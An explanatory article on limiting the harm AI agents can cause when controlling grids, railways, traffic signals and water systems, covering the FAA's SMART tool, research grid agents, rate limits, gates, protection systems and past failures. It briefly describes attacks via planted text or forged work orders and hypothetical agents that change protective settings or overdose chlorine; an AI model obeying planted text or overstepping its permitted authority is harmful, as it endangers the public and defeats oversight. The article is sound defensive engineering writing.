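# Containing errors when AI agents act on shared physical infrastructure

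## What AI agents do in traffic, transit and utility control, and how an error spreads

Roads, railways, airspace, power grids and water systems are shared physical infrastructure, meaning networks that many people depend on at once and no single user controls. Computers have helped run them for decades. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office systems for email and billing. Some of the AI systems now entering this field produce forecasts and recommendations for control-room staff. Others, called AI agents, choose and issue actions through software tools. Researchers have so far tested agents for power grids mainly on simulated networks.

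A wrong action on a shared network can harm people who had no part in it, and restoring a backup will not undo a blackout or a flooded street. A controller's blast radius, the extent of harm that one wrong action can cause before something stops it, therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Most methods for limiting the blast radius are older than AI, and they are hard to follow without some idea of how automated control works.

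### The control loop

Nearly all operational technology runs in the same loop. Sensors measure the physical process. Because they are sparse, noisy and sometimes broken, software estimates the network's condition from their measurements. A person or program then chooses a setpoint, the target value (a voltage, flow, speed or timing) that a controller is meant to hold. An actuator such as a motor, valve or switch moves the equipment toward the setpoint, the process responds, and the sensors measure again. A protection system outside the loop uses separate equipment to stop dangerous conditions, whatever the controller commands.

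On a power grid, meters report voltages and flows every few seconds. A program called a state estimator fits these readings to a model of the network and estimates the values where there are no meters. If demand rises in the early evening, dispatch software might raise a gas plant's setpoint from 200 to 220 megawatts (MW), and the plant's governor would open the fuel valve further. If a short circuit sends a dangerous current down a line, a protective relay opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second, without a signal from the dispatch software.

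At a road junction, the sensors are often wire loops under the pavement that detect the metal in passing vehicles. The signal controller estimates the queue on each approach and divides the signal cycle among them, so the setpoint is a duration, such as 35 seconds of green for the main road. Switches in a roadside cabinet light the lamps. A separate conflict monitor measures the voltage on the lamp circuits and forces the whole junction to flashing red if two crossing approaches show green together.

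Train dispatching works on a longer timescale. Many railways detect which stretch of track each train occupies by passing a small current through the rails, which the train's wheels short out. Dispatching software estimates when the trains will reach a junction, and the dispatcher or the software decides which one goes first. The setpoint is a route and a time. Motors then move the switches, and the signals clear. The protection system is the interlocking, a logic system that blocks any route that conflicts with one already set, so a bad dispatching decision normally delays a train rather than causing a collision.

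In a water system, an AI agent uses readings from a level sensor in a storage tank and flow meters on the mains to estimate how much water the town will draw over the next few hours. It then decides which pumps to run and sets a target tank level or pressure. Pump drives and valves adjust the flow to meet that target. A float switch shuts off the pump before the tank overflows, and a relief valve opens if the pressure climbs too high.

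AI enters these loops at the estimate or at the decision. An error there can spread far because each later stage may work correctly on the wrong input. If the estimate puts a full tank at half full, the pump keeps filling it, as its setpoint requires. The float switch will probably stop the pump, but a protection system covers only the conditions its designers anticipated. Railway interlocking prevents collisions but can't prevent a disrupted timetable. A relay that disconnects a power line to keep it from burning also cuts off the customers at the far end.

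### Three degrees of authority

How much harm an AI system can do through the loop depends heavily on who sends the setpoint. In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out through the usual controls. With action after approval, the agent prepares the complete command, a person accepts it, and software sends it. This saves time and prevents typing errors, but it also removes a check, because nobody has to look at the number to enter it. With action within set bounds, the agent sends commands on its own within limits that people fixed beforehand, such as a change of up to 10 MW at one named plant.

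Conventional software has acted within set bounds for decades. Automatic generation control adjusts power plants every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency, and adaptive traffic signals change their own timing without anyone approving each change. Newer AI has far less authority in the deployments that agencies and the trade press describe in late 2026, where its role is advisory or more modest still. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that electric utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done. *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the state-owned South Carolina utility plans to use AI for weather, load and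 financial planning. AI may already act within set bounds on some live network outside these prominent cases, since operators do not publish everything about how they run their control rooms.

AI carries risk even when it only advises operators. Demand forecasts help operators decide how many power plants to start the next morning, so a bad forecast can leave a grid short of power even if no AI controls any equipment. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's regulators audited the use of AI by the state's utilities and warned that growing use creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

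### SMART, an adviser to American air traffic control

The most prominent case in 2026 is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), a tool of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. In June the FAA awarded the company Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. According to the news site FedScoop, the contract covers a central data platform for the FAA's national command center. SMART is one tool within that platform, although news reports sometimes give the whole sum as its price.

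SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. According to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyze the output and send scheduling recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center forwards them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA also said in an announcement that SMART cannot take over control of an aircraft, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026).

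The tool also has no connection to the systems controllers work on. Reporters asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy whether SMART had contributed to the nationwide ground stop of November 13, which officials blamed on overloaded telecommunications equipment. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Duffy said SMART has no link to STARS, which shows controllers the traffic near airports, or to ERAM, which shows them the traffic at cruising altitude.

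In the control loop, SMART supplies an estimate and a proposed decision. People issue the setpoint (a new route, or a place in the order of arrivals), and the pilot acts as the actuator. A software error can therefore affect an aircraft only through people. If a faulty staffing feed listed an understaffed center as fully staffed, for example, SMART would overstate how much traffic the center can handle, and the specialists might recommend routes through it. The center's own managers would probably reject the recommendation because they know who came to work that morning. They are less able to catch an error about a storm 500 miles away, because much of what they know about it may come from the same data. If everyone accepted the recommendation, the likely harm would be delay and extra workload, and the controllers' duty to separate aircraft would guard against that workload leading to anything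 worse.

The FAA launched SMART on September 21, 2026, for flights at the three large airports around Washington. It later extended the tool to centers in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on November 10 announced its extension to all 22 en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports. According to the agency, the tool helped to find new routes for 180 flights, which on average took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 fewer gallons of fuel. That comes to between three and four flights a day over 50 days, or about 30 hours of flying time. This is a small sample for judging a national system, and the figures cover only benefits. To judge the risk, one would want to know how many recommendations the specialists or local managers turned down, and how many of the accepted ones made things worse.

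### The dispute in Congress

Much of the argument in Congress concerns evidence of this kind. On October 9, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and more than two dozen other lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that frontline staff had heard of the launch only days ahead or not at all. *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the controllers' union said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool. The lawmakers' questions included whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk evaluation, how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether controllers can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it. They also asked whether the Transportation Department classes SMART as "high-impact" AI. A White House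 budget office memorandum puts "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" in that category, which requires testing, independent review and operator training. The two sides could disagree about whether a tool that only advises is part of a traffic control system.

Later in October, Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks, according to Johnsson (2026) in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*. Pope (2026) points out in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that when the FAA then announced the national expansion, it left the October questions on testing and training unanswered. On November 24, a group of 24 House Democrats wrote that they had yet to receive "any substantive information proving the system was properly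 validated." Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that they asked what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed, and raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. They wanted a reply by November 30. The FAA said it would respond to them directly.

The administration defends SMART by pointing to its limited role. Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. Before the launch, a participant in the FAA's AI project also described it as not focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*). The lawmakers reply, in substance, that advice changes what people do. Their October letter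 cites research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked, and the United States is short of controllers.

The tool's lack of a connection to STARS and ERAM limits how much harm an error can do, even if the tool is bad. But it doesn't show whether the tool is good, and the FAA has told the public little about that. The timing does not help the FAA's case. The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. Counted from September 21, the 90 days run until December 20, and the FAA expanded the tool on day 50.

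### Research agents that issue grid commands

Power engineers are building systems with more authority than SMART, though on simulated grids. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents built on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. In one of these systems, Grid-Agent, a planning agent decides how to correct a violation of the grid's operating limits, and a second agent validates the plan in a sandbox. Grid-Agent therefore chooses the corrective action itself, whereas SMART gives a planner something to consider.

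Rojas and colleagues also built and tested their own agents. One of them, GridDebugAgent, worked on 39 contingency cases, in which a grid loses a piece of equipment such as a line or a generator. It repaired 17 and cut the total number of violations by 52.3%. That is useful if the agent only advises, since an engineer can take the 17 repairs and work on the rest by hand, but it would be a poor result for an agent with authority to act, because 22 of the 39 grids would still have problems. In another test, on scheduling electric car charging, an LLM working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered as an agent that passed the arithmetic to a conventional optimization program.

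An LLM produces right and wrong numbers in the same fluent format, so an operator cannot spot a bad number by reading and has to run the trusted software again. Rojas and colleagues describe how a misreported voltage limit can pass into a dispatch decision, and how a contingency violation that the model misses can damage equipment or cause a blackout. They therefore place a gate between the model and the operator. The gate is a check outside the agent that releases or rejects what the agent proposes.

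Some grid agents are meant to assist operators rather than control the grid directly. GridMind, from the US Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory, combines several agents into what the laboratory calls a co-pilot for grid operators. One agent schedules generation, and another feeds weather forecasts into simulated hurricanes to find equipment that might fail. *GridMind* reports consistently correct results on standard grid models with several LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, but gives no error rates. Those LLMs are well behind the best of late 2026, so neither these results nor the 17 of 39 should be taken as an upper limit on what agents can do.

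### Why infrastructure differs from office software

AI agents that edit documents or deploy code can do serious damage, but physical networks add difficulties that office software mostly lacks. One is that a change to one part of the network can overload another. Suppose a town draws 120 MW through two identical power lines, each carrying 60 MW and rated for 100 MW. If an agent disconnects one line by mistake, its load shifts to the other almost at once, putting that line 20 MW over its rating. Unless someone cuts demand quickly, the second line overheats or its protection system disconnects it, and the town loses power, even though the agent's only command was to disconnect the first line.

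The people in that town are also third parties. Unlike a company that chose a faulty office program and can stop using it, a household on a power line has no say over the control room's software and usually has no other supplier.

Software teams can often undo most of an error's effects by restoring the previous version. An operator can reverse a command on a physical network, but its effects may remain. Closing a valve does not bring back the lost water, and a flight that took a needless detour has already burned the fuel. After a blackout, operators have to reconnect power plants and customers in a careful order, which takes far longer than the mistake did.

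Finally, modern networks contain many small devices that run the same software. One home car charger drawing 7 kW has a negligible effect on a grid, but if a single wrong instruction starts 10,000 of them in the same minute, demand jumps by 70 MW, the output of a small power plant. Identical errors add up instead of canceling out, as random errors in separate devices tend to do. Similarly, when 22 air traffic centers receive recommendations from one tool, a flaw in the tool can bias all of them in the same direction.

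### Estimating the damage

A simple estimate makes it easier to see what each safeguard contributes. Harm from a wrong action builds up at some rate until somebody or something notices it, decides what to do and does it. A hard cap, if there is one, stops the build-up early. Recovery then has its own cost. In symbols, with $D$ for the damage, $r$ for the rate of harm, $C$ for the cap and $R$ for the cost of recovery:

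$$D \approx \min\big(r \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}),\; C\big) + R$$

Suppose an agent wrongly changes a power plant's output by 20 MW per minute. Operators need 3 minutes to notice, 2 to decide and 1 to act. The error reaches 20 × 6 = 120 MW. With a cap of 50 MW on the total change, it stops at 50 MW. The cap takes effect after two and a half minutes, half a minute before anyone has noticed a problem. (To add the cost of recovery, one would first have to put everything into a common unit such as dollars or hours of lost supply.)

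The cap lowers the peak error by 58% but the total misplaced energy by only about a third, from 6 megawatt-hours to about 4 over the six minutes. The total falls less because the plant stays at the wrong level until the operators step in, so a quick response is still useful.

Each of the mechanisms for containing errors acts mainly on one term:

| Term | Mechanism | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
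| Rate of harm | Rate limit: a cap on how fast, how often or how much an agent may change something | A limit of 10 MW per minute halves the uncapped error to 60 MW |
| Time to detect | Alarms and sensors that do not depend on the agent's own data | Each minute saved removes 20 MW |
| Time to decide | Override: a person's power to block, stop or replace an agent's action | Permission to stop first and investigate later could save most of the 2 minutes |
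| Time to act | Fallback state: the condition a system enters when the agent fails, loses its connection or meets an override | The plant returns to a known output with no new plan needed |
| Hard cap | Restricted authority, backed by the protection system | The error stops at 50 MW even if nobody ever notices it |
| Cost of recovery | Reversal procedures, and records of what the agent did | Operators know which setpoints to restore, and in what order |

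Gates act before a command reaches the equipment, so they reduce the number of wrong commands that get through but not the damage each one does. Trials reduce the number of wrong commands at an earlier stage. Engineers can test an agent on a network twin, a computer model of the real network that predicts what a command will do. They can also run the agent in shadow mode, where they record its commands without carrying them out and compare them with the commands actually issued. Trials also provide measured values for the rate and the times, which are otherwise guesses.

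The estimate has two weaknesses. It assumes that harm grows steadily, but in the town with two lines, little happens until the second line passes its limit, and then everyone loses power at once. Near such a threshold the formula will greatly underestimate the harm, so a sensible cap has to be well below the threshold. The formula also assumes that operators will detect the error. If the data that misled the agent also leads the operators to think nothing is wrong, the time to detect has no upper bound, and the cap is the only term that still limits the build-up.

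### What conventional failures can teach

Most documented failures of automated control on shared infrastructure come from conventional automation (fixed rules, ordinary software and aging equipment), not AI. AI agents have had little authority over live networks and therefore few chances to fail there, so their short record is weak evidence of safety. The older failures are informative because the damage a command causes does not depend on what chose it. A pump responds to a wrong setpoint in the same way whether a timer, an operator or an LLM produced it, and the alarms, breakers and restart procedures downstream are the same. Official investigators have also reconstructed many of these older failures in detail, whereas there is not yet a long series of AI failures on real grids or railways to study.

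Findings about dead sensors, missed alarms, slow shutdowns and difficult restarts apply to AI agents almost unchanged, but findings about the decision itself apply less well. A conventional controller with a faulty rule will usually repeat the same mistake under the same conditions, so engineers can reproduce it and correct the rule. An LLM-based agent can give different answers to the same case and explain a wrong one persuasively, and correcting one answer gives no assurance that the next will be right.

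## Restricting what an agent can command

Anyone who connects an LLM to equipment has to assume that some of the LLM's commands will be wrong. The simplest precaution is to limit what any command can do, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

### Narrowing the agent's authority

Rojas and colleagues separate an agent's read tools, which fetch or compute information, from its write tools, which change something, for example by sending a control command. Restrictions start with the write tools because each one increases the damage an error can do, while extra read tools add little danger to equipment.

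A well-designed write tool accepts only a closed list of typed commands, meaning that each command has fixed fields and each field takes one kind of value, such as the name of an existing generator or a number of megawatts. Software rejects anything else, including new commands the agent invents in free text. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives an agent on a small simulated grid four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a fraction of the customers at one point, or do nothing.

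A permitted command can still be the wrong one. Rafy tested this with a random command generator standing in for an LLM under attack, set to pick an unsafe command 84% of the time. In 500 trials, the generator produced 421 unsafe commands, and a check of types and numeric ranges released them all. This was inevitable because Rafy made every unsafe command well formed, but it shows the limit of checking only types and ranges. A shorter list of permitted commands is not necessarily safer. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) restricts its simulated agent to doing nothing or disconnecting a single line, which is the action that blacks out the town with two power lines.

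Limits on the range of values an agent can set have been used on live equipment. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLM agents change setpoints on an air-handling plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Every command went through one piece of code, which checked whether the setpoint was on the list for that run, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently made a change, and whether the step and the running total of changes were small enough. The code then wrote the value, read it back and logged the result.

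In one task the agent had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and the only setpoint it could change was the temperature of the supply air, between 15 and 21 °C. The chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree of supply air. The range therefore limits the effect of any command, however foolish:

$$\text{largest effect} = \text{effect per degree} \times \text{width of range} \approx 0.17 \times 6 \approx 1\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

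An engineer can do this calculation without knowing anything about the agent. The engineer can also work backward, dividing the largest tolerable effect by the effect per degree to find the widest safe range. The calculation is reliable only where the effect per degree is known and constant, which is not the case on a power line close to its limit.

Software can enforce a permitted range by rejecting a value outside it or by clipping that value to the nearest permitted one. Rejection is usually better. If an agent sends 180 instead of 18.0, clipping sets the supply air to 21 °C, the highest permitted value, while rejection leaves the setting unchanged. *ThermoLLM* (2026), which tests an LLM on a simulated five-zone building, uses both methods. If the LLM's plan is invalid, the software rejects it, uses fixed rules instead, and clips the setpoints those rules produce.

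Joo and Kim's agents brought the plant into its target band in 12 of 14 runs, but the code rejected 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen named a setpoint that was off limits in that run, nine would have exceeded the cap on total change, and one was too large a step. This 41% rejection rate overstates the agents' errors, because Joo and Kim told them the goal but not which setpoint they could use, so they had to find out from the rejections. Eleven of the 15 off-limits commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply air, so a competent operator might have tried the same thing. Tight limits block some sensible actions along with the bad ones. The cap on total change allowed about 0.5 °C of warming, which was inside the accepted band but slightly short of the 0.6 °C the agent was asked for.

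An operator can also divide authority by area. A city with 200 signalized junctions could put one agent in charge of all of them, or give each of 20 agents a corridor of 10. With 20 agents, a bad plan on one corridor doesn't change the timings at the other 190 junctions, though a queue on that corridor can still back up into the next. Dividing authority also does little to contain a flaw in the model if all 20 agents run the same model and receive the same faulty update at the same time.

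These restrictions work only if the agent can't bypass them. In Rafy's design, the agent holds no credentials for the equipment, and only the software that checks its commands can reach the controls. Telling the agent in its prompt to stay within its corridor is much weaker, because the LLM can misread the instruction and an attacker can try to override it with text planted in a document the agent reads. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes a water-plant agent that inherits a broad permission to "manage water systems" from whoever deployed it and could then push chlorine to toxic levels. He recommends credentials that cover one resource and expire within 5 to 60 minutes. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing such credentials, but the advice is ordinary security practice.

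Finally, the agent should send only setpoints and let a local controller operate the equipment. In the Korean plant, a programmable logic controller (a rugged industrial computer) holds the supply air at the requested temperature even while the agent is busy or disconnected.

Local controllers often limit what outside commands can do. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, an outside command can cut a green light short, but it has no effect while the walk signal or the pedestrian clearance time is running, so a pedestrian halfway across still has time to finish. The handbook also describes how a central computer can download new timings to the junction. Depending on the system, the controller may check them against local minimums or simply overwrite the old ones. An agent with access to these downloads could shorten the pedestrian time itself,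 and the limit on commands would then no longer protect people crossing. Permission to change settings therefore needs at least as much care as permission to issue commands.

### Protection that the agent cannot change

Limits on commands don't protect against a stuck valve or a crossed wire, and the software that enforces them can fail. The protection system beneath them has to work in either case, so it needs its own sensor, its own means of stopping the process, and settings the agent cannot change. It also should not use an LLM. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, advise that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

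The conflict monitor in a traffic-signal cabinet is one of the simplest forms of protection. It measures the lamp circuits themselves, so it catches faulty wiring as well as wrong commands. It responds to conflicting greens and, according to the handbook, can also respond to a clearance interval that is too short, a supply voltage out of range, or the loss of the controller's regular "OK" signal. In each case it overrides the controller and sets the junction flashing red. The Texas transportation department's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for red on every approach after a malfunction, which makes drivers treat the junction as an all-way stop. In California, Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires an independent flasher, and the flashing must continue even if someone removes the controller, the monitor or both.

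If an AI agent orders green lights for two crossing roads, a working monitor will probably prevent a collision, though the error will still frustrate drivers. But the monitor covers only electrical conflicts and a few similar faults, so it won't trip if an agent leaves a side road on red for ten minutes.

On railways, automatic train operation drives the train, accelerating, coasting and stopping at platforms. A separate system, automatic train protection, calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before a point it must not pass, and applies the brakes if the train goes faster. For a braking rate $b$ and a remaining distance $d$, that speed is $\sqrt{2bd}$. If the brakes slow the train by 0.8 meters per second every second, the limit is about 100 km/h at 500 meters and 64 km/h at 200 meters. The interlocking, which blocks conflicting routes, determines where the train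 has to stop.

An AI agent in charge of train operation could run late, waste electricity or miss the platform, but train protection would still stop the train before it hit another. If the agent controlled train protection instead, its errors could cause a crash. News that "AI drives the train" could describe either arrangement, so it is worth finding out which system the agent controls.

Many protective relays on a power grid react more slowly to a small excess of current than to a large one, because a line can carry a slight overload for minutes but a short circuit for only a fraction of a second. Changing the settings on older relays meant going to the substation and turning a dial. Modern relays are small computers, and engineers can often change their settings over a network. To keep an agent from changing them, a utility now has to keep the settings on a channel that isn't connected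 to the agent's network.

### Day tanks and the fluoride overfeed in Sandy, Utah

Some protections use no electronics. Water plants keep treatment chemicals in bulk tanks that may hold weeks of supply, and a stuck pump connected to one can deliver all of it. A day tank is a small tank between the bulk tank and the pump, which staff refill with about one day's supply. If only a person can refill it, no more chemical can enter the water than the day tank holds, whatever the pump, the controller or an agent does. An agent that can open the refill valve could exceed that limit. A draft rule from the Utah Department of Environmental Quality would require fluoride systems to have a second control besides the pump's own, and lists a day tank as one way to provide it.

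A day tank limits the quantity of chemical but not its concentration. An accident in Sandy, a suburb of Salt Lake City, shows how much concentration can matter. The city's Paradise Valley well had been idle since July 2016 when, on December 19, 2018, workers replaced its controller and left its fluoride pump in manual mode, a calibration setting that lets the pump run while no water flows from the well.

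*Investigation Report* (Cooper and Wikstrom, 2019), by a law firm that the city hired, reconstructs what followed. At about 6 p.m. on February 5, 2019, during a snowstorm, the fluoride pump started, perhaps after an unconfirmed power failure. The control-room software had no alarm for this. Nobody made the daily check of the well on February 6, when snow closed city offices. After residents complained of foul-tasting water, an on-call operator looked at the control-room data and correctly confirmed that the well was off, but the display did not show whether the fluoride pump was running. At 1:47 p.m. on February 7, almost 44 hours after the pump started, a compliance officer opened the door of the well house, heard the pump and unplugged it.

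The pump had fed 140 pounds of fluoride solution, about 14 gallons, into the system. Fluoride in some samples reached 40 times the federal threshold, according to Deseret News (2020), which summarizes a later engineering report. The city first thought the contamination covered 50 homes, then expanded the area twice. KSL's *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation continuing* gives the state's count of 239 potential exposure cases, drawn from records that may contain duplicates. The solution is also an acid that corrodes pipes. On February 16, ten days after the first complaint, the state still lacked data showing that lead and copper levels were back to normal, and it made the city tell residents not to drink the water.

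The system lacked a link between the two pumps that would stop the fluoride pump when the well pump was off. Cooper and Wikstrom did not investigate the technical cause, but they remark in a footnote that it should be possible to wire a fluoride pump so that, except during calibration, it runs only when the well pump does. The fluoride pump did have a flow switch, which Deseret News says was stuck open, although the engineers found no indication of a fault in it. The newspaper also says that the pump began to work when an alarm went off and was cleared.

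A full day tank would probably not have prevented the accident. Workers later flushed the well at over 3,000 gallons a minute. Running at that rate all day, with a normal dose of 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per liter, the well would use about 13 gallons of solution if the solution was one-quarter acid by weight. On that assumption, close to a normal day's dose escaped. It did harm because it entered the pipes without a day's worth of well water to dilute it. An empty day tank would have prevented the accident, and there is no reason to keep the tank full while a well is idle.

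No AI was involved. But an agent given only the control-room data would have known no more than the on-call operator did. Wiring that tied the two pumps together would have protected the town from a mistake by either the agent or the operator.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

A fixed range has to be narrow enough for the worst conditions, so it is tighter than necessary the rest of the time. The simplex architecture allows more freedom. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could try new control software on running equipment. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, which could be an AI agent, with a simple one that engineers have shown to be safe from a known set of starting conditions. A switching rule monitors the equipment and hands control to the simple controller when necessary, so engineers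 don't have to prove anything about the agent.

Everything then depends on switching in time. The rule has to act while the simple controller can still recover, allowing for the worst that the agent could do before the switch takes effect. Take a train moving at speed $v$, with emergency brakes as the simple controller. Let $\tau$ be the time between checks plus the time the brakes need to take hold, $a$ the train's strongest acceleration and $b$ its braking rate. The agent may stay in control only while the distance $d$ to the stopping point satisfies

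$$d \ge v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance the train covers before the brakes take hold, and the last is the braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. At 20 meters per second, with $\tau$ of 2 seconds and $b$ of 0.8, a train that holds its speed until the brakes take hold needs 290 meters. If the agent is accelerating the train at 1 meter per second squared, it needs 345. The rule has to use 345 because no one can guarantee what the agent will be doing. A designer who counted only the 250 meters of braking from the current speed would switch 95 meters too late.

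The guarantee holds only if the numbers behind it are accurate. If wet leaves on the rails halve the braking rate, the train needs almost 650 meters to stop instead of 345. The scheme also needs a simple controller that can bring the system to a safe state. A stopped train is generally safe, but a power grid has no equivalent, because shutting it down causes the blackout the controller is meant to prevent.

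### Google's cooling system

The best-known early case of AI control over physical plant combined several of these ideas. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool data centers with less energy. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the next version acted directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud read thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits the operators had written. The data center's local controls then checked the chosen action against their own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional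 rules at any time.

Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao still report that savings in energy per unit of cooling, compared with the historical record, grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. They report much less about safety, and do not say how often the local controls rejected an action or the system fell back to the rules.

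The arrangement resembles simplex, but it intervenes later. Gamble and Gao describe an automatic switch to a neutral state after the AI has violated a safety constraint. Switching that late would be useless on a train, but it can be acceptable in a data center, where servers warm up gradually and engineers can set the constraint well below any harmful temperature.

Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, report that another learning agent could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a Google server floor after just a few hours. Gao later co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for industrial plants. LLMs have made less progress. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviews 15 papers on LLM control of heating and cooling, 12 of which rely entirely on simulation. It concludes that the most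 credible next step is for LLMs to recommend setpoints, subject to approval by a physical model. Joo and Kim's live runs, which appeared a month after that review, are encouraging, but there were only 14, all on one plant.

### When protection spreads the damage

A protective relay disconnects its own line regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid. On August 14, 2003, a relay in Ohio opened the Sammis–Star transmission line, which was only overloaded, because its high current and low voltage matched the relay's setting for a distant short circuit. The load moved to other lines, relays opened those as well, and within ten minutes some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, too, power plants that disconnected to protect themselves helped to spread the collapse. Traffic signals have a milder version of the problem. If an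 agent sends 40 junctions a clearance interval that is too short, the monitor at each junction can respond correctly, and together they can severely slow traffic across a district.

Protection engineers reply that this is a reason to coordinate the settings, since a grid without relays would lose its lines to fire. Coordination involves both timing and thresholds. The relay nearest a fault might act within a tenth of a second while the next one upstream waits four tenths, so that the second disconnects its larger area only if the first fails. In the town with two lines rated at 100 MW, the loss of one puts 120 MW on the other. If the relay on the surviving line opens at 110 MW, the town loses power at once. If it allows up to 150 MW for some minutes, operators have time to cut 20 MW of demand and keep the rest of the town supplied, although the line runs hot in the meantime.

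The reply is correct but incomplete, because engineers base these settings on studies of how they expect the grid to run. An agent looking for cheaper ways to run it may settle on patterns that nobody studied, with lines loaded closer to their thresholds than the engineers assumed. Its permitted range therefore has to stop well short of the relay settings and account for what the remaining lines would carry if one failed. For the two lines in the example, that means a combined limit of 100 MW, even though each line could carry 100 MW by itself. This leaves half the capacity idle on a normal day, which is the kind of waste people buy an optimizing agent to reduce.

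## Testing each command against a model before it is carried out

A gate can allow more commands than a fixed limit can, because it calculates each command's effect on the current state of the network. Opening a particular power line may be harmless at four in the morning but cause a blackout at six in the evening. A gate with an up-to-date model of the network can allow the command in the morning and reject it in the evening.

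### How a gate decides

TwinGridShield, the gate that Rafy built for a small simulated grid, follows the usual sequence. When an agent proposes a command, such as opening a line, the software first checks that the command is well formed, with a valid value in every field. It then applies the command to a network twin, starting from a read-only copy of the latest estimate of the grid's condition, and calculates how power would flow afterward. Finally, it checks whether this predicted state is in the safe set, the states that the operator has declared acceptable. In TwinGridShield, a state is acceptable if the grid has not split into separate parts, no line carries more than its rating, every generator runs between its minimum and maximum, and disconnected demand stays within a set limit.

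If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command goes to the equipment. Otherwise the equipment receives nothing. The gate lists the limits that the command would have broken and refers the case to a human operator or to a separately certified controller. With $x$ for the current state, $a$ for the command, $\hat{x}$ for the predicted state and $S$ for the safe set, the rule is

$$G(x,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \text{ is well formed and } \hat{x}(x,a)\in S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

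and the gate releases the command only if $G = 1$.

This rule doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for issuing a command. A command that an attacker planted in a forged work order gets the same treatment as one issued by mistake, so nobody has to recognize the forgery.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid out of the safe set if every command passes through the gate, the equipment accepts commands from nowhere else, and the twin predicts the relevant quantities exactly. Careful control of credentials can meet the first two conditions. But no model of a real grid is exact, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate the twin is.

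### DC power flow on three buses

TwinGridShield's twin uses DC power flow, a standard simplification. Real grids carry alternating current (AC), in which the voltage swings back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. At the two ends of a loaded line the swings are slightly out of step, and power flows from the end that is ahead to the end that lags. DC power flow treats the flow as proportional to this gap:

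$$f_{ij} = b_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the flow from bus $i$ to bus $j$, and a bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The angle $\theta$ gives the timing of the swing at each bus, and the line's susceptance $b_{ij}$ measures how readily it carries power. At every bus, the power flowing out along the lines must equal generation minus demand.

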